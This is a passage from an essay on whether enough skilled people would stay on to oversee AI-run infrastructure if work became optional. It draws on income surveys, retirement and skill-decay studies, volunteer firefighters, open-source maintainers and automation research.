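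People in less desperate circumstances also seem to value jobs, though the evidence is less clear. TIME (2026) reported on a survey of just over 1,000 people in 60 countries, in which 52% said they would rather live in a world with guaranteed jobs and 39% in one with guaranteed income. The survey averaged fewer than 20 people per country, so the result is only a rough indication. Some respondents may have chosen jobs because they didn't trust a government to keep paying the income.

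### Who would leave for full pay?

*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) put the question more directly in a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind supported the survey. About 81% of respondents were satisfied with their job.

Jacobs sorted workers by their main motive. A third were motivated intrinsically, by purpose, learning or a feeling of contributing to society. Another 26% worked mainly for pay and benefits, 23% for the company and sense of belonging, and 17% for recognition and prestige. These shares were similar across income levels and in white-collar and blue-collar jobs. Well-paid operators are therefore probably no more devoted to their work than anyone else, unless the job attracts unusual people.

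Jacobs then asked what guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, people would need to leave their jobs. Most said they would leave for 100% or less, but 20% said they would stay even if offered 120%. That share was similar among low earners (21%) and high earners (22%).

Loving the job made a fairly small difference. The median intrinsically motivated worker wanted 80% of their salary in exchange for leaving, compared with 70% for the median worker motivated by pay. After Jacobs accounted for income, occupation and country, the average gap was about 2 percentage points, or 5 to 6 when allowing for people who refused every offer. Nearly one in four intrinsically motivated workers refused every offer, slightly more than the one in five among all workers.

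If the roughly 6,000 reactor operators in the United States behaved like the average respondent, only about 1,200 would still be at work after an offer of 120%, which would be disastrous for infrastructure. In the lottery studies, however, 85% to 89% of winners kept working.

### Paid to quit or paid either way

Most of this contradiction probably comes from the terms of the offer. Jacobs writes of people who would "voluntarily leave their job" for a guaranteed income and others who would "refuse a basic income". Nobody would need to refuse the income if they could also keep their job, so the payment almost certainly depended on quitting, whereas lottery winners keep the prize whether or not they quit.

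The difference is enormous. Take the operator from the earlier examples, who earns $72,000 a year:

| Offer | Income after quitting | Income after staying | Gain from a year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full salary, only for quitting | $72,000 | $72,000 | $0 |
| 120% of salary, only for quitting | $86,400 | $72,000 | −$14,400 |
| Full salary, paid either way | $72,000 | $144,000 | $72,000 |

A large lottery prize resembles the third offer. The first two add a very strong substitution effect, because an operator who stays works for nothing under the first and loses $14,400 a year under the second.

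The 20% in Jacobs's survey therefore say they would give up money to keep their job. That is a surprisingly large share, but it doesn't predict how many people would work if everyone received an unconditional income. The lottery winners are a better comparison for that, even though most of them won too little to live on. If a government paid a generous income only to people without a job, however, it would be making every overseer in the country an offer similar to Jacobs's.

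Survey answers about unconditional money are closer to the lottery results. Monash University's *Guaranteed basic income from the perspective of self‐determination theory* cites a 2017 report in which 3% of Europeans said that a basic income would make them quit without looking for another job, while 53% thought other people would stop working entirely. Respondents probably overestimated how many others would stop working, understated their own likelihood of quitting, or both.

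Pelc (2025), in *On Paying Workers to Stop Working*, asked Americans one question about a lottery prize large enough to replace their current income for life, and another about a government programme that would pay the same amount but require them to stop working. The comparison is nearly ideal, but the two offers differ in who pays as well as in whether people must stop working.

In another of Pelc's surveys, people's willingness to stop working depended on who would pay them. Employed people rated on a ten-point scale how willing they would be to stop working if they kept their full salary. The average was 7.07 when the money would come from their former employer and 6.39 when it would come from the government. When the question named no payer, 69% leaned towards accepting and a quarter towards refusing, broadly in line with Jacobs's results.

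Pelc also compared stopping work with working half the usual hours, in both cases for full pay and health insurance from the government. The average willingness was 8.17 for half the hours and 6.86 for stopping, whereas people who cared only about money and free time would prefer to stop. Many people apparently want to keep their job but work much less, which is another reason to offer operators part-time posts.

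More worryingly, Pelc also found that people in occupations more exposed to automation identified less with their job and were more willing to leave it in exchange for money. Perhaps they expected their work to be automated and had begun to detach themselves from it. Operators who watch AI take over most of their tasks might do the same, even if the law requires somebody to stay at the desk.

### Contented retirees

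Retired people already live without a wage, and over 90% of them are satisfied with their lives, according to large American surveys that Chan and colleagues review. One study followed people into retirement and found that the wellbeing of about 70% hardly changed. About 25% became less happy for a while and then recovered, and about 5%, often people who had left stressful jobs, became steadily happier. The study included only people who lived at least about eight years after retiring, so it may have missed some of the unhappiest.

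Choice seems to make much of the difference. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced out, for example by illness, a layoff or having to look after a relative. They report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even when researchers compare people with similar health and income. Unemployed people, by definition, haven't chosen their situation either.

This evidence suggests that people who are free to leave an overseer's job but stay are likely to be more content than people who are stuck in it, and that citizens conscripted as overseers would probably be unhappy. But it also suggests that operators who choose to stop will usually be fine, apart from some risk of cognitive decline, so few will return to work because they are unhappy without it.

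Retirees also find the latent benefits of work outside paid jobs. Volunteering is associated with higher life satisfaction, more purpose and better health, and these benefits appear at one hour a week and increase little beyond two. Healthier and happier people may be more likely to volunteer, so the true effect could be smaller. Still, a weekly morning at a food bank can apparently provide a fair amount of structure and purpose, so employers offering 12-hour shifts have to compete with volunteering for people who want those benefits.

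The type of job also matters. On average, people's sense of purpose falls slightly when they retire, but it often rises among those who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy.

However, today's retirees may be a poor guide to younger people. Most have had a career, and society approves of their leisure. A 25-year-old who has never had a job has neither advantage. They might miss work more than retirees do, or they might not miss it because they never learned what it offers.

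### What does a quiet control room offer?

So far the evidence has concerned work in general. Whether people would choose to oversee AI depends on what that particular job is like.

*Self-determination theory* is a widely used account of why people do things willingly. According to the theory, people have basic psychological needs for autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (feeling effective at what they do) and relatedness (feeling connected to others). People are more likely to enjoy an activity for its own sake when it meets these needs.

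A job that consists of watching a system that rarely fails does badly on competence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system at one desk makes a serious error that only a human can catch once every five years, or every 43,800 hours. An overseer who works 1,800 hours a year for 30 years would be on duty for

30 × 1,800 / 43,800 ≈ 1.2 errors

The overseer would have about one chance in a whole career to do what the job is for. Until then, attentive and inattentive overseers would get the same results, so neither could tell from them how good they were at the job.

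If work were optional, overseers would have more autonomy in choosing the job than they do now. They would still have little on shift, because they can't leave the desk, have to follow procedures and may go for weeks without making an important decision. Relatedness depends on the workplace. A crew in a reactor control room has company all night, whereas a remote agent who helps one self-driving car after another may hardly talk to anyone.

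Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that monitoring AI for long periods can become monotonous, stressful or far removed from the overseer's expertise. They also treat motivation as a condition of effective oversight, so a bored overseer may be a safety problem long before they resign.

To find out what the work feels like, Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they looked for the AI's typical mistakes, concentrated on borderline cases or picked answers that were enjoyable to grade.

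Giving overseers more to do is therefore not enough to make the job satisfying. Checking every decision keeps a person busy, but it can feel pointless when there is too little time to do it properly or the AI is nearly always right. The participants wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI reached its decisions, a way to contribute something that mattered, and contact with other overseers. But they graded for only 20 minutes, which is very different from a tenth year of night shifts at a power company, where the boredom should, if anything, be worse.

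Unlike a grading exercise, control-room work supports a grid and water supply that a city depends on, so it offers more collective purpose than most jobs. Recognition is harder to get. It was the latent benefit that improved most in Marienthal, where neighbours could see the furniture and the gardens. People don't see the blackouts a dispatcher prevents, so they don't thank the dispatcher.

Employers could mix monitoring with more rewarding work, such as planning maintenance or investigating near misses, and offer the shorter hours that Pelc's respondents preferred. Both changes would require more staff. If each person spent 900 hours a year at the desk instead of 1,800, a desk staffed day and night would need 9.7 people instead of 4.9. The employer would have to train all of them, and each would get half as much practice.

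## Volunteer firefighters and open-source maintainers: essential work without wages

Some people already do skilled, inconvenient work on essential systems for little or no pay. Volunteer firefighters protect most small American towns, and volunteer programmers maintain software that companies and governments rely on. Most live on a wage or pension from elsewhere, so we can't use them to estimate how many people would volunteer if nobody needed a wage. We can still learn from them what keeps people at such work and what drives them away.

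### Fewer volunteers, more calls

The United States had 635,100 volunteer firefighters in 2023, or 62% of all its firefighters, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Fire Service Fact Sheet* (2026). That is almost four times the roughly 165,000 people who run the country's grid, reactors, air traffic and water plants. Many Americans are evidently willing to respond to emergencies without a salary.

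However, the number of volunteer firefighters is at a record low. The U.S. Fire Administration's *Retention and Recruitment for the Volunteer Emergency Services* (2023) reports that there were 897,750 in 1984. As the population grew by about 40%, the number of volunteers per 1,000 Americans fell from 3.8 in 1984 to 1.9 in 2023. Most of the decline has come since 2008, with a loss of nearly 200,000 volunteers, according to the National Fire Protection Association's *The Volunteer Crisis* (2026).

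Meanwhile, fire departments have become much busier. Paid and volunteer departments together received about 11 million calls in 1980, according to Conversable Economist's *some facts about fires* (2024), and 42.4 million in 2023, according to NVFC's *2026 Fire Service Infographic* (2026). Of the 2023 calls, 28.4 million were medical and 1.4 million were about fires. Fires have become rarer, so a recruit who joins to fight them will mostly answer medical calls.

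Towns have partly made up for the loss by hiring. The number of paid firefighters rose from about 240,000 in 1980 to 360,000 in 2020. Many rural townships can't afford to hire, but a society rich enough to make work optional presumably could, if people still wanted the wage.

### Does training put people off?

A basic firefighting certificate typically takes 120 hours, or about five months of evenings and weekends for a volunteer. Qualifying as an emergency medical technician takes another 150. Departments often blame these requirements for their trouble finding recruits.

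Ohio is a useful test because volunteer firefighters there can start answering calls after a 36-hour course, while paid firefighters usually need 240 hours. Even so, WYSU's *Mounting problems* (2026) reports that the number of active volunteer certifications has fallen by nearly 15% since January 2020. A short course is clearly not enough to prevent a shortage, although the decline might have been worse with a longer one. One rural chief told the station that his department would lose its main attraction if the state abolished the 36-hour class.

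A study described in NVFC's *Understanding the Role of Training on Volunteer Firefighter Recruitment and Retention* (2026) also found that training hours alone are not the barrier to recruiting and keeping volunteers. The topics and the way departments teach them may matter more, according to NVFC's *"Too Much" Training is Not a Barrier to Volunteer Recruitment and Retention* (2026). Some volunteers leave because they get too little training. One quit because they feared someone would get hurt after the department repeatedly promised classes it never held.

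That fear was reasonable. Ohio's fire marshal says volunteers with 36 hours of training should stay out of burning buildings, but many go in anyway when they think they can save someone. Lowering the training standard may bring in enough volunteers, but it leaves willing people doing work they aren't ready for.

### Why firefighters stay and why they leave

The National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Firefighter Recruitment and Retention Research Report* (2026) surveyed 1,214 volunteers in the summer of 2024, nearly all of them still serving. When those who had considered leaving picked their two main reasons for staying, 70% chose serving the community, 47% chose friendship and camaraderie, and 37% chose enjoying the work. Unlike a grid dispatcher, a small-town firefighter may later meet the people they helped. The sample consists largely of devoted volunteers, since 58% had served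 for at least 20 years and the council recruited respondents through its own newsletters and social media.

For some people, firefighting becomes part of who they are. One former officer still reached for a pager two years after handing in the equipment. David Lemponen of Austinburg, Ohio, was still answering calls at 83, although his family wanted him to stop. He died after a minivan hit him while he was directing traffic at a crash. Few younger people are volunteering to relieve firefighters like him.

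Firefighters also do a lot of routine work, such as restocking ambulances, checking tyre pressures, writing reports and raising money. The U.S. Fire Administration warns that recruits who expected heroics get discouraged when they discover this. Boredom was a major theme in the council's 2020 research but not in its 2024 research, so dull tasks may do less harm than poor treatment by colleagues and chiefs. In the 2024 focus groups, former volunteers complained about cliques, chiefs who ignored safety, insults to women and minorities, and a lack of recognition. When people leave, those who stay get worn out covering for them.

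### Software that everyone uses and few people maintain

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, copy and change free of charge. Most software products include open-source components, each with one or more maintainers who fix its faults and decide which changes to accept. Many of the projects that critical infrastructure depends on have only a small team or a single maintainer, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Maintainer Month 2026* (2026).

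One well-known component is curl, which transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has led the project for almost three decades. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion, more than three for every person alive. Stenberg and a few colleagues earn money by selling support for curl, but most maintainers are unpaid. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* reports on a survey of over 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Tidelift had a commercial interest in the subject, because its business was helping companies to pay maintainers.

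Many maintainers think about giving up. In a late-2022 survey reported in Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 22% had quit at least one project and another 36% had considered it. *Open source maintainers need to go in with open eyes* summarises a more recent report by Miranda Heath, which puts the total at 60%. The main reasons in the 2022 survey were competing priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%) and burnout (44%), while 38% said the pay was too low to make the work worthwhile. A guaranteed income would help with the money and perhaps with the competing priorities, but it wouldn't restore lost interest.

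### AI finds the bugs and people have to judge them

In 2025, most of the AI-generated security reports sent to curl's maintainers were nonsense. The project paid rewards for genuine security flaws, so people submitted whatever a chatbot produced, including reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened. Stenberg added a form that asked whether the reporter had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning them didn't work either, because they could open new accounts. Curl ended the rewards in early 2026.

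The reports then became much better, but the workload increased. Stenberg writes that invented reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Stenberg said that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working longer hours than ever, and his wife had raised concerns about it for the first time.

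Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that a false report is often quick to dismiss, but a good one takes hours or days to assess. One report a day at six hours each would take 42 hours a week, more than a full-time job. At curl, both the number of reports and the time each one takes have gone up because AI has become better at finding problems. With Waymo's taxis, by contrast, fewer requests for human help per mile could offset a growing fleet.

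Other projects still struggle with poor contributions. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey, which found that the largest projects are hit hardest and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern. Part of the cause may be the status that normally attracts people to open source. Employers look at a programmer's public contributions, and Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, suspects that many people now use AI to manufacture them. Neil, who maintains open-source software, writes that contributors can ask a model to find projects, find problems and propose fixes without ever using the software.

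Paid staff can take over some of the sorting. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The title is probably only half right, at least for curl. Stenberg also complains that reports rarely include a fix, but he says that fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Deciding whether a reported flaw is a security problem at all takes longer.

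### XZ Utils: help from the wrong person

XZ Utils is a set of file compression tools that most Linux systems include. In 2022, Lasse Collin was maintaining it almost alone in his spare time. A programmer using the name Jia Tan had been sending him useful changes since late 2021.

That spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that progress was too slow. One wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded people that the project was an unpaid hobby. He added that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role, and another account then urged him to hand the project over. The complaining accounts had almost no other history online, and whoever was behind Jia Tan probably controlled them too.

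By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing new versions of the software. A version released in February 2024 contained a hidden back door that could have given an attacker control of a huge number of servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about a month later because logins on a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

Collin was overworked and shared the job with Jia Tan, who had been competent and reliable for a long time. A sensible manager would have advised the same. But Collin had no employer to check who Jia Tan was and no experienced colleague to review Jia Tan's work. Paying a second maintainer would probably have helped more than recruiting many new volunteers, since the attacker was a volunteer.

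Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted a backdoor in the open-source software XZ Utils, was both willing and able to do the work. A power company can run background checks that a hobby project can't, but if it has two vacancies and one applicant, it will be tempted to vet that applicant less carefully. A shortage of overseers is therefore also a security risk.

### Would people with more free time volunteer more?

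It seems obvious that enough people would volunteer if work became optional. In a survey of the general public for the council's 2026 report, a rigid schedule was the most common obstacle to becoming a volunteer firefighter, at 36%. Both parents worked in 25% of American households with children in 1960 and 66% in 2016. Many employers also no longer let staff leave for an emergency. A department in Rapid City, South Dakota, reports that its most active members are single or retired. The focus groups also suggested that people with flexible schedules and secure finances are easier to keep.

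People with jobs volunteer more often than people without them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 27% of employed Americans volunteered in the year to September 2015, compared with 23% of the unemployed and 21% of people outside the labour force. Volunteering is also most common between the ages of 35 and 44, when people are especially busy. In the OpenResearch trial, people who worked less because of the payments mostly spent the extra time on leisure.

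People may volunteer because somebody asks them, and those with colleagues and children at school know more people who might ask. The U.S. Fire Administration links the later decline partly to retirement, lost social ties and failing health. Many people outside the labour force are ill or caring for someone, so the gap doesn't prove that quitting a job makes a person less likely to volunteer. Part-time workers had the highest volunteering rate, at 31%, which suggests that free time helps when people keep their connections.

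Lack of time may also be more of a socially acceptable excuse for quitting than the real reason. In a 2020 NVFC survey, 37% of current firefighters said volunteers left because it was hard to juggle commitments. Only 8% of former volunteers gave that reason, while 22% mentioned cliques.

Free time seems to have a clearer effect on how many hours volunteers give. In the same Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, the median volunteer aged 65 or over gave 94 hours a year, compared with 52 for volunteers of all ages. Making work optional might therefore lead existing volunteers to give more hours without attracting many new volunteers. It would also weaken one reason to start, because some people join a fire department or an open-source project to improve their job prospects.

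Even 94 hours a year is very little for a control room. Suppose that volunteers gave far more, at five hours a week for 50 weeks. A desk staffed day and night would then need

8,760 / 250 ≈ 35 people

instead of 4.9 full-time employees, and all 35 would need the full training. Firefighters can at least wait at home for a call. In Ohio, this contributes to volunteer departments taking an average of 8.7 minutes to arrive, compared with 6.3 for full-time ones, although rural distances also play a part. A grid operator may have only a few minutes to act, so someone has to be at the desk already. Volunteers would be more useful as a second group who could be called in during a long emergency, provided that they practised often enough to be trusted with the controls.

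## Retirees and teachers waiting for posts: skill after work stops

Former operators are the obvious people to call in during a long emergency because they are already trained. If work became optional, there would be more of them, many probably in their late fifties or early sixties. Their usefulness would depend on how much they could still do after a few years of leisure.

### Pension ages as a quasi-experiment

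People whose memory is failing may retire sooner, so if retirees did worse on memory tests than workers of the same age, that wouldn't show that retirement harms the mind.

Differences in pension rules can help researchers avoid this problem. Many people retire earlier in a country that pays generous pensions at 60 than they would in one that makes them wait until 65, whatever the state of their memory. If 62-year-olds score lower on cognitive tests where pensions start earlier, retirement is a plausible cause. In *Mental Retirement* (2010), Rohwedder and Willis made this comparison using 2004 surveys from the United States, England and 11 European countries, and concluded that early retirement causes a substantial loss of cognitive ability among people in their early sixties. Older people scored higher in the United States, where people retire fairly late, than in Spain, where they tend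 to retire earlier, according to the University of Michigan's *Willis finds those who stay on the job after age 60*.

Americans and Spaniards also differ in schooling, health and much else, and 13 countries are too few to rule out all such differences as explanations. Most later studies find that retirement lowers cognitive scores, but the size of the effect often changes a lot when researchers follow the same people over time or use different pension rules. Mazzonna and Peracchi (2012) found a decline in Europe, while Coe and Zamarro (2011) found no clear relation there. Coe and colleagues (2012) found that blue-collar workers who had been retired longer had better cognitive scores.

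A programme in rural China resembled optional work more closely, because from 2009 it gave participants a stable income if they stopped working after the official retirement age of 60. *Retiring Early Can Be Bad for the Brain* (Route Fifty, 2020), a commentary by one of the researchers who studied the programme, reports that people who joined and retired within a year or two suffered significant cognitive decline. Chan and colleagues treat cognitive decline as an established risk of retirement, but say volunteering and similar activities can reduce it.

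Rohwedder and Willis suggest two reasons for a decline. Retirement often makes daily life less stimulating, and people who expect to retire soon have less reason to do anything mentally demanding at work. If the second reason is right, operators who planned to live on a state income might stop learning years before they left.

All this evidence concerns people around 60 or older. It says little about a 40-year-old who leaves a control room to travel.

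### Greek teachers on a waiting list

Memory tests also can't show whether someone can still do a particular job. In *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis (2020) measured this more directly, using the exam results of teachers' students.

Greece used to promise a public teaching post to everyone with an education degree. There weren't enough posts, so graduates joined a waiting list for their subject, ordered by graduation date. Most waited at least two years. The exact date depended on things like how quickly a lecturer entered the grades, so two equally good mathematics graduates from the same month could be far apart on the list. Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers of the same subject who had graduated in the same month. Those at the back of the list waited about 1.5 years longer than those at the front.

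Each extra year a teacher spent without a formal post lowered their students' exam scores by about 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread). That is nearly a quarter of the difference between an average teacher and one who is one standard deviation better. The students were also 1.8 percentage points less likely to get into university. The waiting times of teachers whose subjects the national exams don't cover, such as music, had no effect on exam scores, as expected if the teaching itself was responsible.

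A teacher who waits a year both forgets things and misses a year of experience. To separate the two, Dinerstein and colleagues compared teachers who had equal experience but had waited for different lengths of time. In national data, an extra year away then lowered scores by 0.044 standard deviations. Their model treats a student's score as the logarithm of the teacher's skill, so the yearly loss of skill is

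1 − e^(−0.044) ≈ 0.043, or 4.3%

A year of teaching adds 6.8%, so a teacher who stays in work gains about 2.5% a year after subtracting the loss.

The true loss could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 8%. The estimate comes mostly from people waiting for their first post, who were losing what they had learned at university. A smaller sample from 22 schools included more experienced teachers and gave a yearly loss of 17.2%, but the margin of error was so wide that they may have lost nothing.

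In a survey of 200 current and former teachers, 54% had given private lessons while waiting for a post. Grid operators can't practise privately on a real grid, so their skills might fade faster. On the other hand, Greek schools neither rewarded nor punished teachers for their results, so teachers had little incentive to keep up their skills. An employer could give former operators an incentive by paying them to pass regular tests.

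### After one, three and five years

If a person loses 4.3% of their remaining skill each year, the share left after three years is

0.957 × 0.957 × 0.957 ≈ 0.88

The table extends this to other absences and compares the person with a colleague who kept working and gained 2.5% a year. Both start at 100. The last column uses the uncertain 17.2% instead.

| Years away | Skill left at 4.3% a year | Colleague who stayed | Returner as a share of colleague | Skill left at 17.2% a year |
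|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 103 | 93% | 83 |
| 3 | 88 | 108 | 81% | 57 |
| 5 | 80 | 113 | 71% | 39 |

Much of the gap after five years comes from the colleague's progress. That part of the gap would be smaller for a veteran, since people usually learn most in their first years in a job.

These percentages depend on the model's scale, so "80" doesn't mean a teacher has forgotten a fifth of the syllabus. After a teacher has spent five years away, their students score about 0.22 standard deviations lower on exams, roughly the difference between having an average teacher and having one who is better than only 17% of colleagues. Many schools would still be glad to have that teacher in a shortage. It is less clear whether a control room should accept an operator with a similar loss of skill, because one wrong decision there can do much more damage than one poor lesson.

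### Unemployed people whose test scores held up

*Skill Depreciation during Unemployment* (Cohen, Johnston and Lindner, 2023) seems to contradict the Greek result. It uses a survey of Germans who became unemployed in 2007 or 2008. Interviewers tested their arithmetic, asked them to remember a list of ten words and had them name as many animals as possible in a minute, then repeated the tests over the following three years.

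People who stayed unemployed did no worse on the measured skills over time than people who quickly found a new job. Yet the earnings of those who found work after 6 to 12 months fell by about 17% relative to those of the quickly re-employed. Changes in the measured skills could explain at most 28% of that drop, and possibly none of it. In American data on people over 50, cognitive scores also stayed flat for up to ten years after a job loss.

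Cohen and colleagues suggest that age explains the disagreement. The Greek teachers were mostly at the start of their careers, and an earlier study found that people who faced high unemployment when young had lower cognitive skills decades later. Skills usually grow until about age 30, so young people who are out of work may fail to gain skills rather than lose ones they had. In that case, optional work would lower overall skill levels if many people never started a career.

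But the two studies also measured different things, which probably matters at least as much. Someone can name as many animals as ever and still have forgotten how to explain calculus to 17-year-olds. The German tests explained only 5% to 8% of the differences in people's earlier earnings, so they left out most of what employers were paying for. Both results can be true if general ability holds up during a few years out of work while skill at a particular job fades.

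The same American data show a clear drop in test scores after retirement, but not during unemployment. A drop of that size usually goes with about 10% lower earnings. The difference between retirement and unemployment is puzzling. Unemployed people may stay sharper because they are looking for work and expect to return, or some people may retire because of a sudden illness that also affects their memory. Cohen and colleagues used the retirement result mainly to show that their tests could detect a decline, and did not investigate its cause. If expecting to return protects people, a former operator who has agreed to be on call might keep more ability than one who has left for good.

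### Which skills fade fastest

A meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on people who learned a task, stopped doing it and took a test later. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports their finding that performance had fallen by almost nothing within a day of training but by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. After a loss of that size, the average person would do about as well as someone in the bottom tenth of a freshly trained group.

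The loss depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Average loss in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Mainly mental | 1.15 |
| Mainly physical | 0.75 |
| Scored on accuracy | 1.02 |
| Scored on speed | 0.33 |
| Continuous, such as tracking a moving target | 1.04 |
| Fixed sequence of steps, such as taking apart a rifle | 0.71 |

The last two rows are doubtful. Older reviews and a later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that people remember continuous tasks better. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, but thought their result was misleading because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental ones. The later meta-analysis did find, as they had, that mentally demanding skills fade faster.

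This is a problem for control rooms, where an overseer's work is mostly mental and accuracy matters more than speed. A returning operator might work at nearly the old pace but make more mistakes, which is more dangerous than being visibly slow.

The figure for absences of more than a year is weak, however, because only 2% of the results, or about four, came from breaks that long. About half came from breaks of a week or less. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) draws on far more evidence, with 1,344 results from 457 reports, but covers only skills that involve physical movement, such as medical procedures. Without regular use, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when the test measured accuracy, and about 13 months when it measured speed.

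A Greek teacher losing 4.3% of their skill a year would take about 16 years to lose half of it. The experiments found much faster loss, partly because they measured it as a share of what training had added, not of total skill. In a hypothetical example, if a course raised a trainee's score from 40% to 80%, losing half of that gain would bring the score down to 60%, still three-quarters of its peak. Many of the experiments also tested people who had only just learned the task, whereas the teachers had studied their subject for years. A veteran dispatcher's everyday judgement may therefore fade slowly, like a teacher's skill, while an emergency procedure learned in a two-day course could be half forgotten within a year.

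### Occasional practice and relearning

Practising now and then seems to slow the loss of skill. Physicians who perform a procedure more often tend to do it better, although better physicians may also attract more patients who need it. Tatel describes studies in which people kept more of a skill by rehearsing it in their heads, which a former operator could do at home without equipment. A certificate alone does little to guarantee that someone still has the skill. In one study, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills.

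Another possible remedy is to keep training people after they can do the task, as armies do with weapon drills. A 1992 meta-analysis found that this moderately improved how much people remembered. Arthur and colleagues found little sign of a benefit, but 87% of the studies they used didn't report enough detail to tell.

Relearning a skill is usually faster than learning it the first time. In 1906 the psychologist Swift reported that he had practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained himself for 11 days. Another psychologist, Hill, tested himself on a typewriter after a break of 25 years and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these early studies had lost some of their skill but regained it with less practice than they had first needed. The evidence comes from a handful of researchers testing themselves or their colleagues on simple tasks, so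 it doesn't show how long a reactor operator would need to retrain.

People may not recover their skills quickly just by returning to work. The Greek teachers' students were as far behind in the second semester as in the first, and slightly further behind in the final exam. But those teachers got little feedback on their results and no reward for improving, so a refresher course with a demanding instructor might work much faster.

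### What a returning overseer would have lost

General cognitive abilities, such as memory and arithmetic, seem to be the smallest problem for a former overseer of working age. They held up through years of unemployment, and the evidence that retirement damages them is mixed and mostly limited to people around 60 or older. An employer could also test them in half an hour.

It is harder to judge whether people's knowledge would stay up to date, because none of these studies measured how fast it goes out of date. Dinerstein and colleagues point out that Greek teachers returned to the same curriculum and technology. An overseer would often return to different software. For instance, an agent who left Waymo before the San Francisco power cut would not know that staff can now mark an area as blacked out. Outdated knowledge can be worse than none if it makes a person confident about how a system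 behaves after the system has changed.

Job-specific skill probably matters most in an emergency. Spain's operators had minutes to foresee how calming an oscillation would affect the voltage, and a once-skilled former colleague would have had no time to relearn how to do this. Employers can keep former staff informed fairly cheaply with a monthly bulletin and a briefing when they arrive. A retired dispatcher can read about a new switching procedure at home, but to practise diagnosing faults properly, they need someone to provide a simulator or a shift at a real desk.

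## Airline pilots and reactor operators: keeping skill under automation

Overseers can lose skill while still on the job if automation takes over the work that kept them in practice. Airlines and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades. Both employ highly trained people to watch mostly automated systems, and the US government sets a *practice floor* for these workers, the minimum amount of recent practice they need to stay qualified.

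### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of the problem. Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operators. The operators therefore keep the hardest tasks, such as dealing with unforeseen faults, but lose the everyday work that taught them how the plant behaves.

An experienced operator who runs a plant by hand can move it smoothly to a new setting with very few adjustments. After years of watching a computer do this, the same person may adjust too much, then overcorrect, and make the process swing back and forth. People usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual at a time when their skill has declined.

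Operators of an automated plant also lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who takes over from a failed computer doesn't have time to do that.

Having people monitor the computer doesn't solve the problem either. If a company installed it because it makes better and faster decisions than people, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The overseer can only judge whether the results look acceptable. This objection is stronger for today's AI than for the industrial controllers of 1983.

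Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work. She also worried that automated plants relied on skills their staff had learned under manual control, which later generations would not have. Her paper is mostly an argument, supported by small studies and examples, but about 30 years later the review *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

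### Wandering attention and too much trust

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick around a blank clock face and report whenever it made a double jump. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded from such experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Her conclusion is slightly too strong, since Mackworth's volunteers still caught most of the jumps. But a control-room shift lasts 8 or 12 hours, and serious faults are far rarer than double jumps.

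The usual remedy is an alarm, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some employers make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Tiredness makes all this worse. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association had experienced "microsleeps". The association represents pilots, so it has an interest in shorter duty hours, and its survey was about fatigue rather than automation.

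*Automation bias* is a different problem, in which people trust an automated aid too much. They miss faults it fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that experts do this too and that training and instructions had not prevented it. So a well-practised operator can still approve a bad decision, and more practice may not help.

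### What 16 airline pilots could still do by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested which skills pilots keep. They put 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a NASA simulator and took away different parts of the automation.

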